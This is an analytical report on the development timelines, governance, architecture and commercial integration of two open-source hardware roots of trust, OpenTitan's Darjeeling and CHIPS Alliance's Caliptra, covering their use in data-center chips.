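Darjeeling has no published start date. lowRISC's *Open Silicon Coalition Rapidly Develops Integrated Secure Execution Environment* (2023) places the architecture work in the same period as Earl Grey's first tapeout, so that work had begun by June 2023. The early release came five months after Earl Grey's RTL freeze. It was far from finished, and in 2024 Ciani and colleagues still described Darjeeling as "announced but not yet fully implemented".

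OpenTitan lists "Darjeeling tapeout" under October 2025 on its history page. But below this heading, OpenTitan reports that Rivos had successfully provisioned a root of trust based on Darjeeling, meaning it had given the chip its keys and identity. Rivos can't have done this before the factory made the chip, so the tapeout must have happened earlier. OpenTitan's list of news articles includes Rivos's own post, whose title also refers to provisioning "During SoC Production". Rivos summarizes the post on its home page, *From Silicon to AI Solutions*, and describes the provisioning as taking place "during the chip production process".

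October 2025 is therefore the date of a provisioning announcement, which implies working silicon, at least for the parts of Darjeeling that provisioning uses, but not that Rivos was making chips in volume. The tapeout was probably between April 2024 and the middle of 2025. eeNews Europe's *Rivos ramps RISC-V with $250m raise* gives the first tapeout as the purpose of the funding round, which The Stack, a technology news site, dates to April 2024. The mid-2025 limit is an estimate that allows a few months for manufacture and testing before the announcement.

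It also isn't clear how closely Rivos's version matches the public one. Rivos had provisioned chips a month before the date of the datasheet copy that still listed unfinished parts. The datasheet may have been out of date, or Rivos may have finished those parts in its own copy, which the project's permissive license allows. If Rivos finished them itself, another integrator couldn't assume that the public code is what worked in silicon.

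In February 2024, lowRISC also planned a third design, Chai, an integrated root of trust with support for secure external flash. lowRISC's project page now lists Earl Grey, Darjeeling and Peppermint but not Chai, though lowRISC doesn't seem to have announced that it cancelled the design. Ortiz's changes let Darjeeling use keys stored in external flash, so the developers may have moved part of Chai's purpose into Darjeeling.

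### Rivos's chip after the sale to Meta

Rivos was designing SoCs that combine server processors with an accelerator for large language models. Of the publicly known uses of OpenTitan, this is the closest to an AI chip. By 3 October 2025, Meta had agreed to buy Rivos, according to Latham & Watkins (2025), Meta's law firm for the deal.

In January 2026, lowRISC (2026) wrote that both OpenTitan designs had "gone into commercial production devices". This is hard to reconcile with The Information's *Meta Bought Rivos to Accelerate Its AI Chip Push. It Isn’t Working*, which reported in June 2026 that Rivos "had yet to mass-produce chips" when Meta bought it. lowRISC may have meant that Rivos was manufacturing and provisioning a chip intended for sale, even if only in small numbers. lowRISC's project page still refers to Rivos's "production server SoCs", but adds that they aren't sold on the open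 market. There is no public evidence of a customer using them.

Meta had planned to build a chip called Olympus largely around Rivos's technology and use it to train its biggest models, but it halted the project after the acquisition. The Information reported that Meta had moved the tapeout of Phoebe, its next chip with Rivos technology, from the first to the second quarter of 2027. A month later, *Meta's Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset* (Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin, 2026) gave the date as 2028 and reported that some people at Meta thought the company could eventually cancel Phoebe too. Meta also laid off about 125 of the 450 employees who had joined from Rivos, and Hayter left.

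Neither article mentions OpenTitan, so it isn't known whether Phoebe will contain Darjeeling. The articles also don't suggest that the root of trust affected Meta's decisions. The reported reasons include changing priorities, an ambitious chip design and unfinished software. An integrated root of trust that works in silicon still won't reach a data center if its host chip doesn't.

### Was Darjeeling faster than Earl Grey?

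About 23 months passed between Darjeeling's early release and Rivos's report of secure provisioning. Earl Grey took 51 months from its announcement to validated samples, and 63 months to the start of production fabrication. This more than twofold difference is too favorable to Darjeeling, because its developers had already implemented much of the design by its first release, whereas most of Earl Grey's design work came after its announcement. Darjeeling's development started no later than June 2023, so it took at least 28 months and possibly much longer.

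The figures also include delays that had little to do with Darjeeling. Rivos had to design its own processors and accelerator, and raise money for the tapeout. A legal dispute with Apple over trade secrets also discouraged some potential customers, according to *From Idea to Exit*, an account by Rivos investor Walden Catalyst. Darjeeling might have reached silicon sooner in a host chip that was closer to completion.

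Shared staff make the comparison even harder. Google, Winbond, Rivos, G+D and zeroRISC all contributed to Darjeeling and belonged to the coalition behind Earl Grey. In April 2024, OpenTitan's developers were still deciding on the features of Earl Grey's production version. Work on one design may have taken engineers away from the other, but fixing a shared block could help both. The partners haven't published how many engineers worked on each design, so outsiders can't convert the months into effort.

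The dates suggest that, with Earl Grey's blocks available, the project could release a first integrated version within months of Earl Grey's freeze. Getting that version into a provisioned chip took almost two more years, and a new integrator might expect about the same if its host chip were also at an early stage.

### What only members receive

Some of the material that saves time isn't in the public repository. Until January 2026, OpenTitan's members were a small group of organizations that contributed money and engineers. lowRISC then introduced two cheaper tiers, bronze and silver, below the existing level of membership, now called gold. Each tier includes everything in the one below it:

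- Bronze members receive training for contributors and full design verification reports.
- Silver members also receive advanced settings for design tools, integration documents and certification documents.
- Gold members also receive tapeout checklists, permission to use the OpenTitan trademark, and early warning of vulnerabilities.

lowRISC intends silver for companies that put OpenTitan blocks in their own SoCs, and gold for those that adopt a complete design such as Darjeeling. It says that the private documents significantly reduce the cost and effort of designing and certifying a product, but it hasn't published an estimate of the saving. lowRISC also sells help with integration and with moving the design to another factory, so it has an interest in presenting membership as valuable. Still, the claim is plausible. The private documents came out of the first OpenTitan-based chips, and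 a company without them would have to work out some of the same steps for itself.

Rivos was already a member and had helped design Darjeeling. A company starting with only the public code would probably take longer than Rivos to complete the same integration. It would also learn of some vulnerabilities later, because only gold members hear about them before a fix is available.

Universities, non-profits and public bodies can join for free and negotiate which benefits they receive. A regulator or research group that wanted to examine the block could therefore ask for the full verification reports without paying for a commercial membership.

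## Caliptra from first specification to version 2.2

AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra in October 2022 and finished version 1.0 about 18 months later. This isn't directly comparable to the 76 months Earl Grey took to get from its announcement to Chromebooks, because Caliptra 1.0 was a set of files that a company could start building into a chip, while Earl Grey after 76 months was a finished chip inside a laptop. The founders also meant the first version of Caliptra to do much less than Earl Grey, because of their reasons for sharing a design.

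### Why the founders wanted one block

A cloud company buys processors, accelerators, network cards and drives from many suppliers, and in 2022 each device might have had its own kind of root of trust or none. This became a bigger problem with confidential computing, which protects a customer's data even while a cloud computer is processing it, because customers may want proof about every device that handles their data. If the processor and the accelerator report their measurements in different formats and the network card reports none, the service that checks the reports needs separate code for the processor and the accelerator, and has to trust the network card without evidence. In slides for Hot Chips (2023), a chip-design conference, the project's engineers called this variety a "massive drain" on operations and on customers' experience.

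The engineers also wanted outsiders to be able to inspect the design. If a small open block records the measurements, an auditor can study that block without seeing the supplier's confidential design of the rest of the chip. Before Caliptra, according to the Open Compute Project, the industry had supplemented inconsistent roots of trust inside chips with separate ones on the motherboard.

*Caliptra*, an article in the semiconductor newsletter SemiAnalysis, reconstructs the project's origin from conversations with engineers at the announcement. Microsoft and Google each wanted a different root of trust in their own chips and their suppliers' chips. AMD received both requests and tried to align them. Nvidia joined a little later. The account is second-hand, but AMD had an obvious reason to seek a common design, since it might otherwise have had to integrate and verify two.

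SemiAnalysis also concluded from conversations that Microsoft and Google would require Caliptra in all the compute, networking and storage-controller chips supplied to their data centers, though the newsletter didn't cite a published policy. Such a requirement would give suppliers a strong reason to adopt the block. Intel stayed out at first. *Chip Giants Finalize Specs Baking Security Into Silicon* (Shah, 2024) reported that Intel was promoting its own on-chip security technology when version 1.0 appeared.

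The founders kept Caliptra's functions to a minimum because a shared block only works if everyone can agree on its contents. Caliptra would identify the chip, measure its firmware and report the results, while something else, such as a separate chip on the board, would handle firmware updates and recovery. CHIPS Alliance argues that this loses no protection, because an attacker with physical access can easily disable updates and recovery wherever a designer puts them. Bryan Kelly, a Microsoft engineer quoted by SemiAnalysis, also favored limiting the functions because, in his experience, managers keep adding unrelated ones to a secure block until it is less secure.

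### Who decides what goes into Caliptra

The four founding companies make up Caliptra's Technical Advisory Committee. It decides major technical issues by a three-quarters vote and controls the project's governance and trademark licensing, according to the CHIPS Alliance presentation *Caliptra*. If each company has one vote, three of the four must agree, so it takes two companies to block a change. The CHIPS Alliance has a separate Technical Advisory Council, which sets high-level policy for all its projects.

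Anyone may use the code, and anyone who signs a contributor agreement may propose changes. *Caliptra Contributing Process*, by Whitehead and Trippel, lets contributors submit small changes directly but requires a written proposal for large ones. Large changes include new hardware components and anything that affects the boot process, the commands or the block's security. The proposal must include a schedule, a test plan and the name of a person or team who will maintain the feature. Contributors may start building before the committee approves the proposal, but the project won't accept the code until after approval.

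Engineers from the founding companies then review the code, run it through proprietary design tools, and repeat the tests in simulation and on an FPGA. This helps outsiders who can't afford the tools, but it also makes them dependent on the founders' time. A governance feature that needed new hardware in Caliptra would have to go through the same procedure and would need a maintainer for as long as it existed.

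The trademark is probably the founders' strongest way to keep the design uniform. They don't want companies to make proprietary versions, but Caliptra's permissive Apache 2.0 license lets anyone modify the code. A company that did so might lose the right to call the result Caliptra. The project has an audit process for the trademark, and CHIPS Alliance's *Our Vision and Priorities for 2026* says the organization was also exploring a conformance or certification program.

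The Open Compute Project publishes the main revisions of the specification. In December 2022, CHIPS Alliance (2022) took over the RTL, the verification suite and the firmware, and Microsoft and Nvidia joined AMD and Google as members. Because two organizations host the work, the specification and the code for a given version can appear on different dates.

### How the 1.x core works

The core of Caliptra 1.x is a small computer inside the host chip. Its processor, VeeR EL2, is an open-source 32-bit RISC-V design. The design presented at Hot Chips has 32 KB of boot ROM, 128 KB of instruction memory and 128 KB of data memory. The host's other components can't write directly to the instruction or data memory, and the hardware blocks further changes to the instruction memory once the boot ROM code has finished running.

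Around the processor are circuits for hashing, keyed hashing, elliptic-curve signatures and random numbers. The design keeps the most important keys away from Caliptra's own firmware as well as from the host:

1. The host's fuses store the chip's secret in encrypted form. After a reset, a hardware engine decrypts it with a key built into the Caliptra design and puts the result in the key vault, a protected memory.
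2. Firmware can't read the vault. It refers to a key by a handle, and the cryptographic circuits fetch the key themselves.
3. The vault can restrict a key to one purpose, such as signing.
4. If someone turns on a debug mode, the hardware erases the secrets.

An attacker who found a firmware bug might therefore be able to misuse a key while controlling the chip, but couldn't copy the key and use it elsewhere.

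Caliptra protects its measurements in a similar way. It keeps them in platform configuration registers (PCRs), which firmware can extend but not overwrite. To extend a register, the chip hashes its old value together with the new measurement:

`PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)`

Malicious firmware that starts late in the boot can add measurements to the register, but it can't undo the effect of earlier ones. Hardware also signs the registers. Firmware can request a signature but can't choose the key or alter the values being signed.

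The host communicates with Caliptra through a mailbox, a 128 KB memory where the host writes commands and reads replies. Caliptra 1.x responds to requests but can't initiate reads or writes to the rest of the host chip. This limits the damage a fault in Caliptra could do and makes the block easier to fit into very different chips. However, it also means Caliptra depends on the host for correct measurements.

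The developers wrote the firmware, including the ROM, in Rust, a programming language designed to prevent common memory errors. This matters most for the ROM because it can't be patched. According to CHIPS Alliance's figures, Caliptra running at 400 MHz boots and generates its chain of DICE keys in less than 200 milliseconds. It then mostly waits for requests.

### Release dates

Each version of Caliptra has up to four parts: the specification, the RTL, the ROM and the firmware that runs after the ROM. The developers number the RTL, ROM and firmware separately. A dash in the table means the project's announcements, roadmap and release list give no separate date.

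| Version | Planned | Specification | RTL | ROM and firmware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | – | 18 October 2022 | Initial code, around October 2022 | – |
| 1.0 | RTL and ROM in August 2023, firmware soon after | March 2024 | Probably February 2024 | – |
| 1.1 | September 2024 | – | – | – |
| 1.2 | – | – | None of its own | – |
| 2.0 | RTL design freeze in October 2024, verified RTL and ROM in February 2025, version as a whole in April 2025 | July 2025 | – | – |
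| 2.1 | September 2025 | – | 15 October 2025 | Listed by May 2026 |
| 2.2 | – | – | – | – |

The sources differ on whether the RTL for the first release was already public when the founders announced the project. In the announcement, AMD described the 0.5 RTL as available through the CHIPS Alliance, and the Hot Chips slides give 18 October 2022 as the day the project became open source. But Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft Azure, wrote in a post with Kelly that the RTL "will be made available". The founders probably published some initial code in October and more later. Either way, they had written a set of specifications before the announcement, so the project began earlier than October 2022, though they didn't give a start date in their announcements.

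CHIPS Alliance's roadmap dates version 1.0 to February 2024, the specification's revision table to March, and Shah's news report to 25 April. These dates most likely mark successive steps of one release, ending with the public announcement in April. The roadmap doesn't specify which component its date refers to, but February would fit the RTL, since the project usually finishes hardware before firmware and documents. Version 1.0 took 16 to 18 months, counting from 18 October 2022.

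At Hot Chips, the engineers said they expected to release the RTL and ROM in August 2023. They didn't name the version, but the only plausible one is 1.0 or a preliminary form of it. The hardware was about six months late if the finished RTL was first released in February 2024, but it may have been on time if the RTL was already out in August and only the complete package came in February.

Version 1.1 fixed bugs and added faster circuits for two kinds of signature. Version 1.2 has no new RTL (the code that describes the hardware). According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases*, the 1.2 firmware runs on 1.0 or 1.1 hardware, so a company that has already manufactured chips can add most of the new functions with an update. One new function, a way to request the chip's certificate later than usual, also needs the 1.2 ROM and therefore a new chip.

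CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra @ OCP Global Summit 2024* (2024) set out a plan for version 2.0 to freeze the RTL design that October, finish verification in February 2025, and complete the specification later together with the firmware. The specification came out in July 2025, three months after the roadmap's date for version 2.0. This wasn't necessarily a delay, since the plan gave no month for the specification.

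In its release list, CHIPS Alliance warns integrators to use RTL version 2.0.2 or later because earlier releases aren't compatible with the 2.0 ROM. An integrator who had already sent an early 2.0 design to the factory could therefore have been left without a suitable official ROM. For a company with a tight schedule, the date when compatible RTL and ROM first became available matters more than the date of the first RTL release.

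The RTL for version 2.1 came out close to the roadmap's target of September 2025. CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced the release on 15 October. Version 2.2 is harder to date. In May 2026, the release list still ended at 2.1. In August, CHIPS Alliance (2026) described version 2.2's new features in the program for a conference on 12–15 October, but gave no release date.

### What versions 2.0 to 2.2 added

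A company that adopts the 1.x core has to build much of what surrounds the core, including the fuses and the logic that starts the rest of the chip. To reduce this work, the developers created the Caliptra Subsystem, an optional larger design that includes the core.

The subsystem contains another VeeR processor, the Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU). It runs firmware specific to the host chip and can handle tasks such as resets and initial settings. The Caliptra core loads this firmware, checks its signature and measures it. The MCU has no cryptographic circuits and relies on the core for every cryptographic operation, so chip companies can write their own control firmware without direct access to the keys. The developers also gave VeeR a less privileged operating mode, which lets an operating system isolate programs from one another.

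Two other new blocks take over work that integrators previously did themselves. The fuse controller manages the permanently programmed memory, and a chip company can extend it to hold its own settings. The life-cycle controller determines, for example, who may unlock the chip's debug functions.

#### Adams Bridge

Version 1.0 could already check firmware signatures made with LMS, a hash-based post-quantum scheme like Earl Grey's SLH-DSA. LMS works well for a manufacturer that signs a limited number of firmware releases. It is awkward for attestation because a chip may have to sign attestations throughout its life, but each LMS key can make only a fixed number of signatures and the signer must never reuse any part of the key.

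Adams Bridge is a hardware accelerator for newer post-quantum algorithms. Microsoft developed it, according to the market analysis firm ABI Research. In Caliptra 2.0, it supports ML-DSA, a signature scheme without that limit. Caliptra can use ML-DSA for both firmware and attestation. Version 2.1 added ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a secret key. Adams Bridge also has countermeasures against side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers a key from the circuit's power use or timing.

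OpenTitan's developers postponed hardware for the same two algorithms to Earl Grey 2, whereas Caliptra's RTL included both by October 2025. Manufacturing a chip with that RTL is a later step.

#### Streaming boot

Many chips load their firmware from flash memory on the circuit board. With streaming boot, another component in the server sends the firmware to the chip each time the machine starts, and Caliptra verifies it before it runs. The device can then do without its own flash memory, and a server can recover a device whose firmware is damaged.

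Versions 2.0 and 2.1 receive the firmware over I3C, a simple bus for connecting chips, or over a connection inside the host chip. Version 2.2 adds USB 2.0. After boot, the subsystem can hand control of the USB connection to another microcontroller in the host, so it can also carry management messages.

#### L.O.C.K.

Caliptra 2.1 implements OCP L.O.C.K. (Layered Open-source Cryptographic Key management), which protects the keys of self-encrypting drives. Microsoft developed L.O.C.K. with Google and the storage manufacturers Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm. Hardware keeps the keys isolated, and after an owner erases a drive, the drive can attest to the erasure. This would let a data center reuse or sell a drive with evidence that nobody can read the old data.

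The developers released the 2.1 RTL in October 2025, before they had finalized the L.O.C.K. specification. The published specification was then still a second release candidate for version 1.0, which *OCP LOCK Integration* (Halvorsen, Lundin and Andersen, 2025) gave as the official text. An integrator who adopted L.O.C.K. immediately took some risk that the specification would change.

L.O.C.K. is also far from the narrow purpose that the founders described in 2022. They have partly kept to that purpose by putting recovery and chip control in the subsystem, so a company can still integrate the core alone. But the demands on the core keep growing too. For the October 2026 conference, engineers from Marvell and Altera planned to present a way for Caliptra to distribute encryption keys to other blocks across a host chip. Kelly's warning about added functions may apply to Caliptra itself, though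 each of these functions is at least related to security.

### Which blocks came from OpenTitan

Karol Gugala of Antmicro, the engineering company that took over the maintenance of VeeR, wrote in *Making VeeR EL2 Caliptra 2.0-ready* (2024) that Caliptra reuses "a number of OpenTitan peripheral cores". Gugala didn't list them, but the likely ones can be identified from other documents.

The fuse controller is the clearest case. CHIPS Alliance's *Additional Resources* lists documents describing a controller for one-time-programmable memory, a serial port (UART), a power manager and the TileLink bus, and OpenTitan has components with the same names and functions. Another listed document, *Analog Sensor Top Technical Specification*, has the same title as OpenTitan's. However, developers often copy documents along with code, so a listed document doesn't prove that Caliptra uses the block it describes.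 CHIPS Alliance leaves the analog design in particular to integrators.

The life-cycle controller probably comes from OpenTitan too, since OpenTitan has one that does the same job. The blocks for AES encryption, keyed hashing (KMAC) and random numbers (CSRNG) have the same names as OpenTitan blocks. For version 2.2, lowRISC worked with Google and Microsoft on broader tests of these three blocks and several others. lowRISC's involvement makes a common origin more likely but doesn't prove it.

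Caliptra's processor, VeeR, was an existing open-source design, and Antmicro wrote the I3C block for the subsystem. CHIPS Alliance's integration guide for Caliptra also links to public repositories outside OpenTitan for a bus, a SHA-256 hashing circuit and a serial-memory controller.

Caliptra's developers didn't add the fuse and life-cycle controllers until version 2.0, so reusing OpenTitan's designs for these blocks can't explain how quickly they finished 1.0, but it is a better explanation for the pace of 2.0. By the planned RTL freeze in October 2024, OpenTitan's versions had already worked in silicon, in Earl Grey's engineering samples. Caliptra's developers still had to configure the fuse controller for a different set of secrets and connect it to a different core, so only part of that evidence applied to Caliptra.

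### Caliptra and OpenTitan at the same stages

Unlike Earl Grey's 76 months, Caliptra's 18 months did not include manufacturing or product integration. When version 1.0 came out, Shah reported that chips with Caliptra would start to reach the market in 2026, at least 38 months after Caliptra was announced.

The fairest comparison stops at the completed logic design. All the figures below start from each project's public announcement.

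| Stage | OpenTitan | Caliptra |
|---|---|---|
| First complete design | 43 months (Earl Grey's RTL freeze) | 16 to 18 months (version 1.0) |
| Revised design | More than 53 months (Earl Grey's production version) | About 23 months (version 1.1) |
| Design with fuse and life-cycle controllers | 43 months (Earl Grey's RTL freeze) | 33 to 36 months (specification 2.0 and RTL 2.1) |

By this measure, Caliptra's first design took a bit less than half as long as OpenTitan's, not a quarter. The figures for the revised designs are only roughly comparable because Caliptra 1.1 was a modest update, while Earl Grey's developers changed 25 blocks for the production version. They still had hardening and verification to finish when they settled its features in April 2024.

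The starting points may differ as well. OpenTitan had a private phase of 10 to 22 months before its announcement. Caliptra also had a period of confidential work, since its engineers said at Hot Chips in 2023 that participants no longer needed nondisclosure agreements, but the length of that period is unknown. If it was as long as OpenTitan's, Caliptra version 1.0 took 26 to 40 months, compared with 53 to 65 months for OpenTitan's first complete design. The difference would still be large, but the ratio would be smaller than the ratio calculated from public dates.

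Scope probably explains most of the difference. Earl Grey is a whole chip of about 35 blocks, including flash memory, a USB port and power control. Caliptra 1.0 was a processor with some memory, a few cryptographic circuits, a vault and a mailbox, and needed no peripherals. It also left more of the protection against physical attack to others. Earl Grey's engineering samples already had two processors that checked each other's results, whereas CHIPS Alliance reported on the same technique for VeeR only in June 2026.

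The subsystem supports this explanation. By the time Caliptra had fuse and life-cycle controllers and more external connections, about three years had passed since its announcement, close to OpenTitan's 43 months. The comparison is inexact. Caliptra 2.x contains post-quantum hardware that Earl Grey lacks, but its developers could build on version 1.x and OpenTitan's blocks.

Reusing VeeR must have helped from the start, because it came with a complete set of tests. Antmicro still had to clean up the processor's code, extend its tests and add the new operating mode. For the subsystem, Gugala's team wanted bus tests that anyone could run with open-source tools. Western Digital had published a suitable test package, but no open-source simulator could run it, so Antmicro first had to improve one. A single company with commercial tools could have skipped that step.

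It is harder to tell how much corporate staffing contributed. Four of the world's largest technology companies assigned engineers to Caliptra and later set up a fund for joint investment. Mains (2026), in *CHIPS Alliance 2025*, credits this collaboration with reducing time to market, but he led the organization and gives no figure. Google and several chip and storage companies also backed OpenTitan. Neither project has published how many people worked on it, so outsiders can't tell whether Caliptra had more engineers or just an easier task.

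The founders had an unusually direct reason to finish Caliptra because Google and Microsoft had committed to using it in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips. A delay could have kept it out of a generation of expensive products. This may have made it easier to agree on a small first version and postpone the rest to 2.0.

A completed release may not mean the same level of testing in both projects. OpenTitan's design and verification grades were public for most of Earl Grey's blocks at the RTL freeze, but CHIPS Alliance's release list has no such grades for Caliptra. The expanded tests for version 2.2 cover blocks that were already in earlier releases, including AES and the VeeR processor, so Caliptra's developers released those blocks while useful verification remained. OpenTitan's developers did the same with their engineering samples, but they could fix the problems they found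 in another tapeout, which an integrator who puts Caliptra straight into a production chip may not have planned for.

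## Putting Caliptra into commercial data-center chips

A company that downloads Caliptra gets the RTL, the firmware and the tests. It still has to supply memories, fuses, a source of randomness, a clock, resets and a bus connection. It also has to lay out the circuits, write firmware for the rest of the chip and arrange for secret keys at the factory. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Integration Specification*, version 2.0.3, covers these tasks and states what evidence the company should produce for each requirement.

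### Fitting the core into the host's design

The integrator first chooses between two modes. In passive mode, the host chip starts itself and sends its measurements to the Caliptra core, which can't begin transfers on the host's bus. In subsystem mode, Caliptra can begin transfers and helps load the host's firmware. The choice affects the wiring. For example, subsystem mode requires Caliptra's own random number generator, while passive mode also allows the host to supply random numbers.

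Caliptra's code includes connections for memories but not the memories, since each factory has its own designs for them. *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025) gives the size as 521 KB for firmware plus 64 KB for Adams Bridge, the post-quantum accelerator. The memories must deliver data within one clock cycle, and most need seven extra bits for every 32 bits of data so that Caliptra can correct errors. The host chip may repair faulty memory cells when the power comes on. It may not do so during a warm reset, which restarts the logic without cutting the power, because Caliptra still needs the memories' contents. If a host repairs its memories at every reset, its designers must make an exception for Caliptra's.

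The clock has to come from an oscillator on the chip. An attacker who controlled an external clock could stop it or briefly speed it up, which can make a processor skip an instruction. Engineers also have to give every component on the bus an identifier that no other component can use. Caliptra checks these identifiers to decide which components may write fuse values or send it commands, so a careless assignment could give one component another's permissions.

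Turning the RTL into gates can weaken Caliptra's security. Caliptra uses redundant logic to resist deliberately induced faults and side-channel attacks, but design tools normally remove redundant logic to save space. A chip could lose this protection and still pass every functional test. To prevent this, the integrator replaces seven kinds of generic cells with cells from the factory's library, keeps a special tag in their names, and instructs the tools not to remove tagged cells. These replacements are among the few code changes that CHIPS Alliance expects. The integrator then has to check that the finished gates still match the RTL. CHIPS Alliance hadn't yet run its own formal comparison of the two when it published version 2.0.3.

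The physical layout also has to meet the timing requirements. CHIPS Alliance reports that the core runs at 400 MHz in an advanced manufacturing process, but each integrator has to show that it reaches this speed in its own process. Kelly counts about 1.64 million logic gates in the complete subsystem, nearly a third of them in Adams Bridge, which provides post-quantum support.

Some of Caliptra's waivers are valid only if the host behaves in a certain way. CHIPS Alliance analyzed signals that pass between parts of the core with different resets, found several possible errors, and waived them all as acceptable. One of these waivers requires the host to stop all bus traffic before it resets Caliptra. An integrator that copied this waiver without adding the safeguard would reintroduce the fault.

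### Secrets that go in before the tapeout

The host also has to supply two secret keys. A 256-bit obfuscation key decrypts the chip's unique secret, and a 512-bit key authenticates the certificate request that a new chip makes at the factory. The 512-bit key seems to address the weakness in version 1.0 that let an attacker submit a false request.

Engineers normally build both keys into the circuit just before the tapeout, which limits how many people see them. They also have to keep the keys out of the scan chain, the test wiring through which factory equipment reads a chip's internal state. Every chip from the same layout has the same keys, so a leak would affect all of them, and replacing a key would require a new layout.

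The integrator can avoid this problem for the obfuscation key by using a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that turns tiny random differences between chips into a value unique to each chip. Nobody then has to choose the key or build it into the layout, but the integrator has to obtain a PUF that works reliably in its manufacturing process.

### From the first samples to a provisioned chip

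Some settings have to wait until the first samples arrive. Caliptra's random number generator needs a physical noise source, and the quality of the noise depends on the manufactured circuit. At start-up, the ROM tests the source and rejects samples that look suspicious. One test looks for the same value too many times in a row, with this limit:

`limit = 40 / H + 1`

H is the number of bits of real randomness in each sample, and 40 sets the rate of false alarms. A perfect one-bit source has H = 1 and a limit of 41, which is Caliptra's default. CHIPS Alliance gives an example with H = 0.5 and a limit of 81. Keeping the default for that source would raise the chance that a given run of samples triggers a false alarm from about one in a trillion to one in a million. Rejecting too many samples can stall the boot, so CHIPS Alliance recommends measuring the noise on the actual silicon before choosing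 the limits.

In passive mode, the host can provide random numbers from its own generator instead. This is convenient early in a project, but CHIPS Alliance warns that it gives weaker protection against attacks that disturb the ROM while it runs. For FIPS compliance, fixed hardware in the host has to answer Caliptra's requests for these numbers, because firmware might tamper with them.

The integrator also writes the host firmware. Fixed code in the host passes the fuse values to Caliptra at each cold start, and the host must then report measurements of all its changeable code and settings. For example, a code change in a repository of QEMU, an open-source emulator, adds boot code for ASPEED's AST2700, a server management chip that includes Caliptra. The code looks up each firmware image in a list, copies it from storage to the right memory, and starts the chip's other processors in order.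 For the subsystem's control processor, CHIPS Alliance offers a reference ROM and development tools that an integrator can start from.

Five requirements in the integration specification call for a test on silicon, and all five concern fuses. For instance, the integrator has to show that nobody can read the fuses through debug circuits once the chip is in its production state. For most other requirements, the integrator only has to state in writing that it has complied. A buyer who wants stronger evidence would need an independent review of the finished chip.

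Finally, the manufacturer programs a secret into each chip's fuses and issues a certificate for the identity key that Caliptra derives from it. A dishonest or careless worker could leak the secret, put the same one into several chips, or sign a certificate for a device that isn't genuine. CHIPS Alliance advises manufacturers to adopt policies against all three, but the chip's design can't enforce them.

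### Conditions for using the name

An integrator needs the founders' permission to use the Caliptra trademark. CHIPS Alliance's 2025 slides list the trademark, OCP S.A.F.E. and FIPS 140-3 as the compliance goals for the control processor's software kit. An integrator that wants the name therefore has to allow time for an audit, but the project hasn't said how long an audit takes.

The integration rules also limit what a company can add. Caliptra has 64 general-purpose input wires for future features. CHIPS Alliance has given only one of them a function, and integrators must fix the other 63 at zero. A company that wanted to feed a location signal into Caliptra through these wires would first have to persuade CHIPS Alliance to define that use. Alternatively, it could build the feature elsewhere in the host chip and have Caliptra measure the feature's firmware.

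### The founders' target dates

Caliptra was meant for AI chips from the start. In 2022, Microsoft's *Delivering Consistency and Transparency for Cloud Hardware Security* described it as a block for processors, GPUs and accelerators. SemiAnalysis reported that Google and Microsoft aimed to have it in their own chips in 2024, and that AMD aimed to follow soon after.

These dates left little room for delay, because Caliptra 1.0 wasn't complete until early 2024. Earl Grey took eight months to go from RTL freeze to validated samples, and a server processor is much larger. Even if the rest of a host chip had been ready when Caliptra 1.0 came out, the chip's first samples would probably not have arrived before late 2024. A company could have started from earlier code, but it would have risked manufacturing a version with known faults.

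Shah later gave 2026 as the date for the first chips on the market. This doesn't prove a two-year delay, because SemiAnalysis may have meant tapeouts or samples, and Google and Microsoft can use their own chips without selling them. Google engineer Andrés Lagar-Cavilla told Shah in April 2024 that Google was already building Caliptra into its own designs and working with suppliers to include it in theirs, but this doesn't show that any chip had been manufactured.

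In *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft engineer writing as Bryankel (2025), presumably Bryan Kelly, claimed "broad adoption" of Caliptra since version 1.0 but didn't name a chip. In slides from the same year, Kelly wrote that Microsoft was deploying the Azure Integrated HSM, a security chip that protects cryptographic keys, in all new Azure servers in 2025. The slides list Caliptra separately, so that statement doesn't show that Caliptra was in those servers.

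The founders have since introduced new data-center chips. AMD launched its Venice processors and MI455X accelerators in July 2026, in a rack with 18 processors and 72 accelerators. Microsoft's *Maia 200* describes an AI accelerator that the company already uses in its data centers, alongside its Cobalt 200 processor. But these chips may not contain Caliptra, since their designers may have kept an existing root of trust for another generation. The same is true of Google's Axion processors and TPUs (its AI accelerators) and Nvidia's Vera Rubin. In the statements about Caliptra described above, the founders don't name a specific chip that contains it.

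### Suppliers with named products

The clearest evidence of Caliptra in silicon comes from ASPEED, which isn't one of Caliptra's founders. Its AST2700 is a baseboard management controller, a small computer that lets operators monitor and restart a server remotely. According to the Taipei Times (2025), ASPEED unveiled the chip at the Computex trade show in 2024 and planned volume production for the first quarter of 2026. ServeTheHome's *This is the ASPEED AST2700 Next-Gen BMC* (2025) shows the AST2700 on a server module at Computex 2025 and lists Caliptra among the chip's features, so ASPEED had manufactured at least some samples by then.

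It is less certain whether the AST2700 has shipped. In June 2026, ASPEED's chairman said he expected the shift to the AST2700 to help drive growth the following year, according to Central News Agency's *ASPEED* (2026). His statement is consistent with a chip that had entered production but wasn't yet selling in large numbers, but it doesn't confirm that production began on schedule or that a data center was already using the chip.

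The version of Caliptra in the AST2700 is also unclear. Magazine Industry USA's *ASPEED and Cupola360 Showcase Integrated Data Center Management* (2026) reports that the AST2700 and three newer ASPEED chips use version 2.x. But ASPEED unveiled the AST2700 in 2024, and the Caliptra roadmap dates version 2.0 to April 2025. ASPEED may have used unfinished 2.0 code or changed the design later. The boot code in QEMU's repository supports revisions A1 and A2 of the chip, which by the usual naming convention would be the second and third versions. ASPEED therefore probably needed at least two respins, though possibly for reasons unrelated to Caliptra.

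A management chip such as the AST2700 was a natural first place to put Caliptra. It uses a 12-nanometer process, which is older and cheaper than the 3-nanometer process of Maia 200, and its maker, ASPEED, needs to sell to cloud companies. If Google and Microsoft were going to require Caliptra from their suppliers, as SemiAnalysis expected, ASPEED had a strong reason to adopt it early. But Caliptra in a management controller lets that controller prove its identity and what firmware it runs, without giving the AI accelerators in the same server a trustworthy identity.

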